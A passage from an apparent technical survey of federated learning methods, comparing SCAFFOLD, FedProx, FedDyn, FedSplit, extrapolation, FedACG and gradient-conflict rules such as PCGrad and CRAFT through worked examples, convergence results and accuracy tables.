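The last term is the error. Its length is at most $\delta\|\theta_c - \theta_t\|$, where $\delta$ is the curvature dissimilarity. This bound does not depend on gradient dissimilarity, so it holds however far apart the clients' optima are. In the example, if the shared model is at 0, client 1's corrected gradient is $\theta_1 - 2$, while the pooled gradient is $2.5\,\theta_1 - 2$. The two are equal at the start of the round and differ more as the client moves away from 0.

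This error affects how fast SCAFFOLD converges, and whether it does, but not where. If both clients train their tilted losses to convergence in every round, the distance to the optimum is multiplied by

$$1 - \bar a\cdot\overline{1/a},$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean curvature and $\overline{1/a}$ the mean of the inverse curvatures. For equal curvatures this is zero, so one round is enough. For curvatures 1 and 4 it is $1 - 2.5 \times 0.625 = -0.56$, and the model overshoots but converges. For curvatures 1 and 10 it is about −2, so the error doubles every round. The pooled optimum is still a fixed point in that case, but the model moves away from it unless clients take fewer or smaller steps.

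For strongly convex quadratics with full participation and exact gradients, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed is of order $(L + \delta H)/(\mu H)$, up to a logarithmic factor. Increasing the number of local steps, $H$, reduces the number of rounds until $H$ reaches about $L/\delta$, after which more steps mainly add computation.

Extending this beyond quadratics took six years. Tovmasyan, Hanzely and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity*, proved that for general convex losses with exact gradients, the error after $R$ rounds is of order

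$$\Big(\frac{L}{H} + \delta\Big)\frac{D^2}{R},$$

and that this is the best possible guarantee for the version they study, which uses option I and a constant step size. In the earlier example, with 100 rounds of 50 steps and $\delta$ at 1% of $L$, this gives $0.0003\,LD^2$, against $0.0012\,LD^2$ for FedAvg. SCAFFOLD's figure holds wherever the clients' optima are, whereas FedAvg's assumes that they share one. (These figures leave out constants, and the control variates double the number of gradients that each client computes.)

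### The original tests

Karimireddy and colleagues trained logistic regression on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters in the style of MNIST, with 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. They either sorted all the data by label or gave each client 10% IID data and sorted the rest. The table gives the rounds needed to reach 50% test accuracy, where one epoch is five local steps.

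| Data | Method | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | FedAvg | 258 | 428 | 711 | over 1,000 |
| Sorted | SCAFFOLD | 77 | 152 | 286 | 266 |
| 10% IID | FedAvg | 74 | 34 | 25 | 18 |
| 10% IID | SCAFFOLD | 62 | 20 | 16 | 11 |

SGD with one full-data step per client needed 317 rounds on the sorted data and 365 on the split where a tenth of the data was IID. SCAFFOLD was always faster than FedAvg, but on the sorted data it also became slower as clients did more local work. The theory predicts this if sorting makes the clients' curvatures very different. Making a tenth of the data IID was enough for local steps to help both methods.

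A second experiment used a target of 45%. With sorted data and five epochs, FedAvg reached it in 179 rounds and SCAFFOLD in 143. Reaching 50% took FedAvg another 249 rounds and SCAFFOLD only nine. A biased method would slow down like this as it neared the point where it settles, although different step sizes for the two targets could also contribute.

The gain was smaller for a neural network with two layers. After 1,000 rounds on sorted data, the best test accuracy was 76.6% for SGD, 78.7% for FedAvg and 80.1% for SCAFFOLD. Karimireddy and colleagues wrote that they needed much more extensive experiments before drawing conclusions.

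### Noise that the correction leaves behind

SCAFFOLD does not remove the bias caused by gradient noise. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) showed that for strongly convex losses, the remaining bias is the same, to first order in the step size $\gamma$, as that of FedAvg with identical clients. The bias also has higher-order terms that do not shrink with more clients.

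The same analysis shows that, to reach a typical distance $\epsilon$ from $\theta^*$, SCAFFOLD needs a number of rounds of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$, while FedAvg needs order $1/\epsilon$. It also shows that the number of gradients each client must compute is inversely proportional to the number of clients, up to a limit. In simulations with 100 local steps, SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg throughout. Its error kept falling as the number of clients grew to 10,000 for linear regression, but stopped falling at about 1,000 for logistic regression, as expected for a loss with a nonzero third derivative.

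### Deep networks

Lee, Khazaei and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning*, compared many methods using 100 clients, ten active per round, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The table gives test accuracy after a fixed number of rounds. FedPVR, from *On the effectiveness of partial variance reduction in federated learning*, applies SCAFFOLD's correction only to the last part of the network. FedProx appears below.

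| Dataset | FedAvg | FedProx | FedPVR | SCAFFOLD | SCAFFOLD's local computing time relative to FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 67.9% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 2.06× |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.3% | 47.6% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 1.77× |
| House numbers | 87.1% | 88.3% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 1.43× |
| FEMNIST | 83.5% | 83.2% | 83.6% | 84.1% | 2.27× |

Only the CIFAR-10 gain is substantial. SCAFFOLD also sent twice as much data per round as FedAvg, so FedAvg could have run twice as many rounds for the same traffic. FedPVR avoids nearly all of that extra traffic but gains less on CIFAR-10.

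In *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026), SCAFFOLD collapsed in all five CIFAR-10 runs and four of five FEMNIST runs, but on the Shakespeare dialogue data it was the most accurate method tested, 4.8 points ahead of the paper's own method. The paper did not tune SCAFFOLD as it did the other methods. It attributes the collapses to long local training by clients that take part only about every tenth round, and says a tuned comparison would be needed to show whether they are intrinsic to SCAFFOLD.

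In *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*, Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) offer a reason why SCAFFOLD does not usually beat FedAvg on deep networks. When gradient descent trains a network, the largest curvature (the sharpness) tends to rise to a level set by the step size $\gamma$, called the edge of stability, which is around $2/\gamma$ in ordinary training. A control variate is out of date by an amount of order $\gamma H$ times the sharpness, because that is how far a gradient can change over a round of $H$ local steps. Convergence proofs therefore usually require this product to stay below a constant, often 1 or less. But in the experiments the sharpness settled at a level inversely proportional to $\gamma$ and almost unaffected by $H$, so the product grows with $H$ whatever the step size.

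In one run with $\gamma = 0.005$, the sharpness levelled off at about 1,250. With the paper's usual 32 local steps, the product of $\gamma$, the sharpness and the number of local steps is then 200. Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how far each algorithm's update was from the pooled gradient. For SCAFFOLD, this error rose and fell with the sharpness, while FedAvg's was fairly insensitive to it.

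The evidence is a correlation on small networks with eight clients and 5,000 images, and the argument overlooks how control-variate errors can cancel. These errors enter the correction through both $v_c$ and $v$, with opposite signs, so they partly cancel if clients share the same sharp directions. This is why Tovmasyan and colleagues need only $\gamma H\delta$ to be small. Their proof covers convex losses and option I, where all clients compute control variates at the same model. Khandelwal and colleagues used option II, where each client averages gradients along its own path, so less of the error cancels. High sharpness probably does the most harm when clients' losses are sharp in different directions.

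### FedProx limits drift but keeps a bias

FedProx takes a simpler approach. With its penalty for leaving the shared model, each client minimises

$$f_c(\theta) + \frac{1}{2s}\|\theta - \theta_t\|^2,$$

where the proximal step $s$ sets how far it can go. In practice, clients take a limited number of gradient steps on this loss.

If a client with curvature $a$ minimises its penalised loss exactly, it covers a fraction $sa/(1 + sa)$ of the distance to its own optimum. With $s = 1$, client 1 in the example covers 0.5 of the distance and client 2 covers 0.8, so the server's average settles at $0.8/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.615$. The penalty limits drift, since client 1 stops at 0.308 instead of reaching 0. But client 2 gets 62% of the weight, while the pooled loss gives it 80%.

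Pathak and Wainwright showed that, in general, FedProx settles where the clients' gradients cancel at the end points of their local training, which is different from requiring them to cancel at the shared model. Here the gradients at the end points are 0.308 and −0.308.

A smaller proximal step reduces the bias but also slows training. With $s = 0.1$, the settling point is 0.759, and each round removes only about 19% of the remaining distance. Malekmohammadi and colleagues point out that FedProx reaches the pooled optimum for convex losses if $s$ shrinks over time at a suitable rate, such as $1/t$ in round $t$, and the server averages the models from all rounds with weights proportional to $s$. In their experiments on least squares and logistic regression, a fixed step converged within a few hundred rounds, while a shrinking step took longer but reached a better solution. On a convolutional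 network, larger steps worked best.

### FedDyn and FedSplit

Both of these methods keep FedProx's penalty and add a stored vector at each client that moves the fixed point to the right place.

FedDyn, from *Federated Learning Based on Dynamic Regularization* (2021), tilts the client's loss as SCAFFOLD does. Client $c$ stores an estimate $v_c$ of its gradient and minimises

$$f_c(\theta) - \langle v_c, \theta\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_t\|^2.$$

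At the minimum $\theta_c$ of the client's modified objective, the gradient of its original loss is $v_c - \lambda(\theta_c - \theta_t)$, which becomes the new $v_c$. The server keeps the average $v$ of the $v_c$ over all clients and sets the next model to the average of the returned models minus $v/\lambda$. It can update $v$ from the returned models alone, so clients send nothing extra.

When FedDyn converges, the estimates stop changing, so every client returns the model it received and $v_c$ equals the client's gradient at the shared model. The server's adjustment must also be zero, so these gradients average to zero, which is the condition for the pooled optimum. In the example, the estimates end at 0.8 and −0.8, the same values as SCAFFOLD's control variates.

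Pathak and Wainwright's FedSplit moves the centre of the penalty instead. Each client stores a vector $z_c$, and the shared model $\theta_t$ is the average of these vectors. The client minimises its loss with the penalty centred on $2\theta_t - z_c$ to get $y_c$, then replaces $z_c$ with $z_c + 2(y_c - \theta_t)$. At a fixed point, $y_c = \theta_t$ for every client, which requires $s\nabla f_c(\theta_t) = \theta_t - z_c$. The right-hand sides average to zero because $\theta_t$ is the average of the $z_c$, so the gradients also average to zero.

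With $s = 1$ in the example, the stored vectors at rest are 0 and 1.6. Client 1's own loss pulls its model down towards 0 and its penalty pulls it up towards 1.6, and the two balance at 0.8. Client 2's loss pulls its model up towards 1 and its penalty pulls it down towards 0, and these also balance at 0.8.

FedSplit converges quickly on strongly convex losses. If clients solve their local problems exactly and use the best $s$, its error is bounded by a quantity that is multiplied by $1 - 2/(\sqrt{\kappa_0} + 1)$ each round. For curvatures between 1 and 4, this factor is one third, compared with 0.6 for gradient descent. Inexact local solutions leave an error floor, but in Pathak and Wainwright's logistic regression with ten clients, ten gradient steps per round matched exact solutions down to an error below one in a million.

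Malekmohammadi and colleagues proved that the argument for this speed requires strong convexity. Without it, there is no reason to expect FedSplit to converge this fast, or to converge at all if the loss is also non-convex. Averaging each new set of stored vectors with the previous one gives a slower variant that converges for all convex losses. In their tests on a convolutional network for MNIST digits, having the correct fixed point brought no visible advantage, and the best results came from FedAvg with many local steps and another method with a biased fixed point.

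### Cancelling the bias by extrapolation

Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, a classical technique from numerical analysis, leaves the clients' updates alone and corrects the final model. The bias of FedAvg is roughly proportional to $\gamma$, so a run with step size $2\gamma$ has about twice the bias of a run with $\gamma$. Mangold and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on FedAvg's bias, therefore run it twice and combine the results as

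$$2\,\theta(\gamma) - \theta(2\gamma).$$

Extrapolating from two step sizes cancels the first-order bias and leaves higher-order terms. In the example with five local steps, FedAvg settles at 0.748 for $\gamma = 0.05$ and at 0.693 for $\gamma = 0.1$. Twice the first value minus the second is 0.804, so the error falls from 0.052 to 0.004. A single longer run with $\gamma = 0.025$ would still have an error of 0.025. With ten local steps, the extrapolated model is at 0.776, an error of 0.024, because the remaining terms grow quickly with $\gamma H$.

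Extrapolation also reduces the bias from gradient noise, which SCAFFOLD does not reduce. Mangold and colleagues compared the two methods on logistic regression with ten clients and two synthetic datasets. On noisy data split evenly among the clients, extrapolation reduced the bias and SCAFFOLD did not. On low-noise data where half the clients had shuffled labels, SCAFFOLD removed the bias and extrapolation removed only part of it.

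The guarantee covers strongly convex losses. Two training runs of a neural network may end near different minima, and a combination that lies outside both of them may not be a good model.

### Sending momentum to the clients

Stored vectors are useful only if the same clients return. *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning with Accelerated Client Gradient* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2024) introduces FedACG, which gives clients information about the others' gradients without storing anything on the clients. The server keeps a momentum $m_t$, a decaying sum of past average updates, and sends out $\theta_t + \lambda m_t$ instead of $\theta_t$. Clients therefore start their local steps further along the direction of recent average updates. Each client's loss also includes a FedProx-style penalty for moving away from this starting point. The server sends only one model, so communication is the same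 as in FedAvg.

This does not correct the fixed point. If the shared model has stopped moving, the momentum is zero, so the clients start from the shared model and their average update must be zero. FedAvg's fixed point meets the same condition, but without the penalty. With exact gradients, no penalty and five local steps of size 0.1, the example would again settle at 0.693.

FedACG nevertheless did very well on deep networks. Kim and colleagues trained an 18-layer network for 1,000 rounds on a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.3$, using either 100 clients with 5% taking part per round or 500 clients with 2%. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

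| Method | CIFAR-10, 100 clients | CIFAR-10, 500 | CIFAR-100, 100 clients | CIFAR-100, 500 | Tiny-ImageNet, 100 clients | Tiny-ImageNet, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 38.1 | 35.4 | 29.5 |
| FedProx | 82.7 | 70.8 | 48.3 | 36.2 | 35.5 | 31.7 |
| Server momentum only | 85.5 | 77.5 | 53.3 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 33.3 |
| FedDyn | 88.1 | 77.9 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 29.5 |
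| FedACG | 89.1 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 48.4 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

FedDyn, unlike server momentum, has the correct fixed point in theory. With 100 clients, FedDyn led server momentum by about 2.6 points on each dataset. With 500 clients, it led by half a point or less on two datasets and trailed by nearly four points on the third. A client in the larger group took part only about once every 50 rounds, so its stored gradient was usually old. The larger group also had a fifth as much data per client, which may account for some of the change.

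FedACG beat FedDyn in every column of the table, even though FedACG's fixed point is biased. Over 1,000 rounds, faster and steadier training seems to have mattered more than where the algorithm would eventually converge.

### What each method requires

The table compares the methods' results on the two-client example and their practical requirements. Stored state and communication are given relative to FedAvg, and a "vector" has one entry per model parameter.

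| Method | Settles at | Stored on each client | Communication | If only some clients take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, $H = 5$ | 0.693 | Nothing | 1× | Works, with more noise |
| FedProx, $s = 1$ | 0.615 | Nothing | 1× | Works, with more noise |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.8 | One vector | 2× | Converges, but old control variates slow it |
| FedDyn | 0.8 | One vector | 1× | Designed for it, but stored gradients age |
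| FedSplit | 0.8 | One vector | 1× | No established guarantee |
| Extrapolation, $H = 5$ | 0.804 | Nothing | 2×, for two runs | Theory assumes that all take part |
| FedACG, $H = 5$, no penalty | 0.693 | Nothing | 1× | Works, and needs no earlier participation |

Old control variates can do harm even when all clients have the same loss and the right correction is zero. A client that last took part 20 rounds ago has a control variate from a much earlier model, so $v - v_c$ is not zero and adds error to its local steps. Tovmasyan and colleagues proved that this error can keep SCAFFOLD with sampled clients from getting the full benefit of extra local steps, even when the clients are identical.

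SCAFFOLD has almost no effect when the clients are millions of phones, most of which train a given model at most once. A new client has $v_c = 0$, and $v$ stays close to zero because it is an average over all clients, with those that have never taken part counted as zero. The algorithm is then nearly the same as FedAvg but sends twice as much data. Ten hospitals that all train in every round avoid this problem, and each can easily store an extra vector.

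## Can the server remove conflicts when it combines updates?

Some methods keep FedAvg's local training and change how the server combines the results. They look for a combined update that conflicts with as few clients' updates as possible. At the pooled optimum, however, updates from clients with different optima must conflict, so a rule that avoids conflict may stop before reaching that optimum or move away from it.

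Here $g_c$ is client $c$'s gradient or, when clients take several local steps, its update with the sign reversed. The server steps in the direction opposite to the combined vector.

### Projecting away the conflict

The idea comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks and each task has its own loss. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a rule called PCGrad. Whenever $g_i \cdot g_j < 0$, it replaces

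$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j,$$

which removes the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$. PCGrad takes each task's gradient through all the others in random order, always projecting against their original gradients, and then adds up the results.

For example, two equally weighted clients with gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(-3, 4)$ conflict because the inner product of their gradients is −30. Their plain average is $(3.5, 2)$. Its inner product with client 2's gradient is −2.5, so a small step would raise client 2's loss. Projection turns the first gradient into $(10,0) + \tfrac{30}{25}(-3,4) = (6.4, 4.8)$ and the second into $(-3,4) + \tfrac{30}{100}(10,0) = (0, 4)$. The average of the projected gradients is $(3.2, 4.4)$, which has a positive inner product with both original gradients.

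If the two gradients are equally long, projection does not change the direction of their sum. When the cosine between them is $c < 0$, the projected gradients add up to $(1 - c)(g_1 + g_2)$. At $c = -0.5$, the server takes a step 1.5 times as long as it would without projection, which it could also do by raising its step size.

Yu and colleagues think conflict is harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the curvature is high. A step along the average then helps the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and hurts the other task more. Conflict alone is not harmful in their view, because averaging gives the right direction for the joint loss. One of their theorems gives conditions under which a projected step reaches a lower loss than a plain one. It requires a step size of at least $2/\ell$, where $\ell$ is a lower bound on the curvature along the joint gradient.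 At that step size, plain gradient descent overshoots so far that it does not lower the loss, which a smaller step would also prevent.

*Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedFV, which adapts projection to federated learning. The server sorts the clients by training loss and projects against those with the highest loss last, because later projections can partly undo earlier ones. It also keeps every client's latest update and projects the combined update against those of recently active clients that are absent from the current round. Finally, it rescales the result to the length of the plain average.

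FedGH, which Zhang and colleagues proposed after measuring conflicts on CIFAR-10, is closer to the original PCGrad. It applies PCGrad's random-order rule to the client updates without rescaling.

### The shortest combination

Another approach treats every client's loss as a separate objective. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning Meets Multi-objective Optimization*, let the server choose the weights that make the combined vector as short as possible:

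$$d = \sum_c \lambda_c g_c, \qquad \lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda_c \ge 0,\ \sum_c \lambda_c = 1} \Big\|\sum_c \lambda_c g_c\Big\|^2.$$

This works because every client's gradient satisfies $g_c \cdot d \ge \|d\|^2$. If one did not, shifting some weight towards that client would make $d$ shorter still. So unless $d$ is zero, a small enough step lowers every client's loss.

For the two gradients above, the best weights are about 0.30 and 0.70. They give $d = (0.86, 2.81)$, which has an inner product of 8.6 with each gradient. The client with the longer gradient gets the smaller weight.

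Hu and colleagues' full method, FedMGDA+, first scales each update to length one, so that a client cannot gain influence by multiplying its loss by a constant. It also limits how far $\lambda$ may move from preset weights. If the limit is zero, the result is a fixed weighted average.

### Correcting the previous update

ConFIG, originally a method for training networks on physics equations, fixes the inner products in advance. Let the rows of $U$ be the clients' updates scaled to length one, and let $p$ be the vector of their data shares. ConFIG returns the shortest vector that satisfies $Ug = p$. *CRAFT* keeps these constraints but looks for the vector closest to a reference $\hat g$, the previous round's global update scaled to length one. The solution has a closed form:

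$$g = \hat g + U^{\dagger}(p - U\hat g).$$

The pseudoinverse $U^\dagger$ gives the smallest correction that meets every constraint. If the constraints contradict each other, it gives the smallest correction that minimizes the least-squares error. In the first round, the reference is zero and CRAFT is the same as ConFIG.

In the example, the unit vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and both shares are 0.5. The constraints $x = 0.5$ and $-0.6x + 0.8y = 0.5$ give $(0.5, 1)$. With a third parameter that affects neither client's loss and a reference $\hat g = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the correction is $(-0.1, 1, 0)$ and the new update is $(0.5, 1, 0.8)$. The third component of this update comes entirely from earlier rounds. The reference already had a positive inner product with client 1's unit vector, but the correction lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5. Because the constraints are equalities, CRAFT changes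 the reference even where there is no conflict.

The table compares the rules on these two gradients. The last column shows how fast each direction lowers the pooled loss per unit of distance, for a very small step.

| Rule | Combined vector | Inner product with $g_1$ | Inner product with $g_2$ | Fall in pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (3.5, 2) | 35 | −2.5 | 4.03 |
| Projection | (3.2, 4.4) | 32 | 8 | 3.68 |
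| Shortest combination | (0.86, 2.81) | 8.6 | 8.6 | 2.94 |
| Same, unit-length gradients | (0.2, 0.4) | 2 | 1 | 3.35 |
| ConFIG, or CRAFT's first round | (0.5, 1) | 5 | 2.5 | 3.35 |

The plain average must rank first in that column because it is the pooled gradient, which is the steepest direction for the pooled loss. The other rules give up some progress on the pooled loss so that client 2's loss falls as well. The vectors in the last two rows point in the same direction, but their lengths differ. As two clients become more opposed, the shortest combination of their unit vectors shrinks towards zero, while ConFIG's vector must grow to keep its inner products at 0.5.

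### Where these rules stop

Since the clients' weighted gradients cancel at the pooled optimum, every direction $d$ satisfies

$$\sum_c p_c\,(g_c \cdot d) = 0.$$

The inner products cannot all be positive, so no server rule can produce a direction there that lowers every client's loss to first order.

Points with this property are Pareto-stationary. In the definition Wang, Fan and colleagues use, this means that some weights $\lambda_c \ge 0$ that add up to one make $\sum_c \lambda_c \nabla f_c$ zero. The pooled optimum qualifies, with $\lambda = p$, but so does any point where the gradients cancel under different weights. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) notes that there can be infinitely many optimal trade-offs. *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, says the main weakness of methods that return a single solution is a lack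 of control over which one they find.

The shortest combination is zero at every Pareto-stationary point, so the model stops at the first one it reaches. In the running example, with curvatures 1 and 4, optima at 0 and 1 and the pooled optimum at 0.8, the two gradients have opposite signs everywhere between 0 and 1. Every point in that interval is therefore Pareto-stationary, and a model that starts at 0.3, for example, never moves. With small steps, a model that starts at 2 stops at 1, which is client 2's own optimum. A model that starts at −1 stops at 0, where the pooled loss is 1.0, compared with 0.2 at the pooled optimum.

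Projection has the same problem. If the parameter starts at 2 and clients take one local step of size 0.1 per round, projection gives the same updates as plain averaging until the parameter reaches 0.96. There the two gradients point in opposite directions, and because the model has only one parameter, projection removes both completely, so the parameter stays at 0.96.

The problem looks worse than it is with only one parameter, because two gradients can then only be perfectly aligned or perfectly opposed. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex tasks with any number of parameters, PCGrad converges either to the joint optimum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect gradient noise to make exact opposition unlikely in practice.

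With three clients, projection can also leave the pooled optimum after reaching it. Suppose the clients have equal weights and their gradients at $\theta^*$ are

$$g_1 = (2, 0), \qquad g_2 = (-1, 1), \qquad g_3 = (-1, -1).$$

These add up to zero, so plain averaging with one local step stays put. FedGH's rule does the following.

- Client 1 conflicts with both others. Projecting against client 2 gives $(1, 1)$, and projecting that against client 3 gives $(0, 0)$. The other order gives zero as well.
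- Client 2 conflicts only with client 1. If it meets client 1 first, it becomes $(0, 1)$, which now conflicts with client 3, and it ends at $(-0.5, 0.5)$. If it meets client 3 first, it ends at $(0, 1)$.
- Client 3 is the mirror image of client 2, ending at $(-0.5, -0.5)$ or $(0, -1)$.

Averaged over the random orders, the projected gradients add up to $(-0.5, 0)$, so the model drifts away from the pooled optimum. This drift raises client 1's loss, since $(-0.5, 0) \cdot (2, 0) = -1$. The plain average did not conflict with client 1, so projection created this conflict.

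Yu and colleagues extend their convergence result to more than two tasks, but only by assuming that the projected update always has a cosine of at least ½ with the plain gradient. That assumption fails near this point, where the plain gradient can be arbitrarily short and point in any direction while the expected projected update stays close to $(-0.5, 0)$. Wang, Fan and colleagues rely on the same assumption for FedFV. Their rescaling makes the step zero at the exact optimum, but slightly away from it the step can still point the wrong way. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) says PCGrad is hard to analyse because it has no clear objective at each step.

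### What CRAFT's theorem assumes

CRAFT's convergence theorem looks stronger. If every client participates and takes one exact local step, and the server step size is suitable, the average squared length of the pooled gradient over $T$ rounds falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. More local steps add an error proportional to the local step size. The paper stresses that the theorem requires no assumptions about how the data are distributed.

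But it does assume that the constraints can be met and that the global update never exceeds some length $G$, and together these conditions restrict the clients heavily. With one local step, the constraint for client $c$ says that $\nabla f_c \cdot g = p_c\|\nabla f_c\|$. Multiply by $p_c$, add over the clients, and use the fact that an inner product cannot exceed the product of the lengths:

$$\sum_c p_c^2\,\|\nabla f_c\| = \nabla f \cdot g \le \|\nabla f\|\,\|g\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|g\| \ge \frac{\sum_c p_c^2\,\|\nabla f_c\|}{\|\nabla f\|}.$$

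As the pooled gradient approaches zero, the update has to grow without limit unless every client's gradient approaches zero too. For two equally weighted clients, ConFIG's vector has length 1.1 when the cosine between them is −0.6 and 7.1 when it is −0.99. A fixed $G$ therefore allows convergence only towards a point where every client's gradient is zero. If clients share such a point, FedAvg has no bias either. If they don't, the theorem's assumptions eventually fail as training approaches the pooled optimum.

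The paper suggests clipping the update to enforce the limit, but clipping breaks the alignment constraints. The version of the theorem that allows for broken constraints has an extra error term that need not vanish.

At the pooled optimum, the constraints contradict each other and CRAFT falls back on least squares. For the three gradients above, it returns about $(-0.069, 0)$, so it moves off the optimum in the same direction as projection. If each client's loss also has curvature 1 in every direction and the server takes small steps, CRAFT settles where the three gradients, scaled to unit length, sum to zero. This point is the geometric median of the clients' optima, and it is at about $(0.42, 0)$ if the pooled optimum is at $(0, 0)$. Normalisation has the same effect here as a very tight clipping threshold.

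That calculation requires fewer parameters than clients. A neural network has far more parameters than there are clients, so the constraints are usually feasible and the update is never zero. The model therefore cannot converge with a fixed server step size.

### How projection performed

Wang, Fan and colleagues tested FedFV on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, most of which held two classes, and sampled ten per round. In the reported runs, each client computed one gradient on its full data, so FedAvg had no bias from local steps. Mean client accuracy was 46.9% for FedAvg and 48.6% for projection among the sampled clients. Using stored updates from the last ten rounds raised the mean to 50.4%. Accuracy for the worst-off 5% of clients rose more, from 19.8% to 32.2%. FedMGDA+ also improved accuracy for the worst-off clients, but its best mean was 45.7%, slightly below FedAvg's.

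The other FedFV experiment had three clients, each holding one kind of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. All three took part in every round, so FedAvg was exactly gradient descent on the pooled loss. FedAvg reached a mean accuracy of 80.4%, and FedFV reached 80.5% when it projected every client's gradient. When FedFV did not project the gradients of the two clients with the highest losses, accuracy on shirts rose from 64.3% to 77.9%, while pullovers fell from 87.0% to 81.5% and T-shirts from 90.0% to 81.5%. The mean hardly moved, as one would expect if FedFV mainly changes the compromise between clients. On CIFAR-10, some of its advantage probably comes from the stored updates, which stand in for clients that the server did not sample.

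Zhang and colleagues tested FedGH with five local passes per round for 100 rounds. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Clients | Dirichlet α | FedAvg | FedAvg with FedGH | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 75.28% | 75.61% | +0.33 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 68.66% | 70.67% | +2.01 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 64.93% | 64.75% | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 69.74% | 72.23% | +2.49 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 67.21% | 67.04% | −0.17 |

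The gain is larger on the more uneven split, as expected if conflict lowers accuracy. But all the main results come from a single random seed and the last round of training, and on uneven data the change varies from −0.2 to +2.5 points, with no clear trend as the number of clients increases. Adding FedGH to FedDecorr, another federated method, lowered accuracy at $\alpha = 0.1$ from 61.0% to 60.6%, though the paper describes the improvements as consistent.

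FedGH also needed fewer rounds to reach a given accuracy. It took 499 rounds instead of 784 to reach 75% on FEMNIST, and 25 instead of 28 to reach 60% on CIFAR-10. Some of this speedup may come from a larger server step, since projection can lengthen the combined update and FedGH does not rescale it. A comparison with FedAvg at a tuned server step size would have shown whether it does.

A related method, FedMGC, projects only against a selected group of "dominant" gradients. Wang, Mao and colleagues report in *Joint Focal Loss and Dominant Gradient Correction for Gradient Conflict* that it beat FedAvg by 3.9 points on CIFAR-10. FedMGC also changes the clients' loss function to give rare classes more weight, so that figure measures the combined effect of both changes. Wang and colleagues justify the method by saying that conflict makes the aggregated update miss the optimum, but this is false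 when each client takes a single exact step.

### How much of CRAFT's gain comes from removing conflict?

CRAFT's results are much more striking. The table gives mean client accuracy with 1,000 clients. On FEMNIST, the server sampled ten clients per round. On CIFAR-10, split with $\alpha = 0.1$, it sampled 100 per round, and the model was a 20-layer network.

| Method | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
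| FedAvg | 57.0% | 35.6% |
| Server momentum | 65.5% | 46.3% |
| FedMGDA+ | 38.6% | 23.5% |
| FedFV | 48.9% | 42.1% |
| FedLF (layer-wise fairness) | 42.6% | 50.1% |
| ConFIG | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| CRAFT | 70.6% | 80.6% |

Three earlier methods for avoiding conflict fell well below FedAvg on FEMNIST, so avoiding conflict was clearly not enough to improve accuracy there.

According to the paper's appendix, each client kept a fifth of its own data for testing, and the reported accuracies are averages over clients. On CIFAR-10, each client had roughly ten test images, often from only one or two classes, which helps explain how the best tenth of clients scored 100%. All clients used the same shared model, so these small test sets do not favour CRAFT in any obvious way. But the accuracy measure weights all clients equally, whereas the pooled loss weights them by how much data they have.

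A bigger concern is that FedAvg was probably still far from converged. With about 50 images per client and batches of 20, a local pass took only two or three steps, and the accuracies are from round 500. If conflict was holding FedAvg back, more similar clients should have helped it a great deal. In Gwardys and colleagues' FedAvg runs, the average almost never opposed a client at $\alpha = 1$. Yet from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $\alpha = 1$, FedAvg's accuracy rose only from 35.6% to 39.0%, while CRAFT's rose from 80.6% to 81.2%, so the gap barely narrowed. The step-size search also capped the server step at 1, which may have kept FedAvg slow. With a smaller network and 100 clients, FedAvg reached 63.6% and CRAFT 72.2%.

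Unlike plain averaging, CRAFT scales every update to length one, imposes the alignment constraints, starts from the previous update, and does all of this separately in each layer. The paper's ablations on CIFAR-10 remove the last two features.

| Version | 10 clients per round | 50 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 26.0% | 33.7% | 35.6% |
| ConFIG (neither) | 30.0% | 54.5% | 52.5% |
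| With reference only | 36.1% | 61.3% | 46.2% |
| Layer by layer only | 29.7% | 60.9% | 69.8% |
| CRAFT (both) | 41.7% | 73.1% | 80.6% |

With 100 clients per round, applying ConFIG layer by layer adds 17 points, and the reference then adds another 11. If the server instead treats the network as one long vector, the reference lowers the score at that client count. With ten clients, layer-wise treatment helps only when combined with the reference. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, ConFIG scored 9.4%, the layer-wise version without the reference scored 22.1%, and the full method scored 32.5%.

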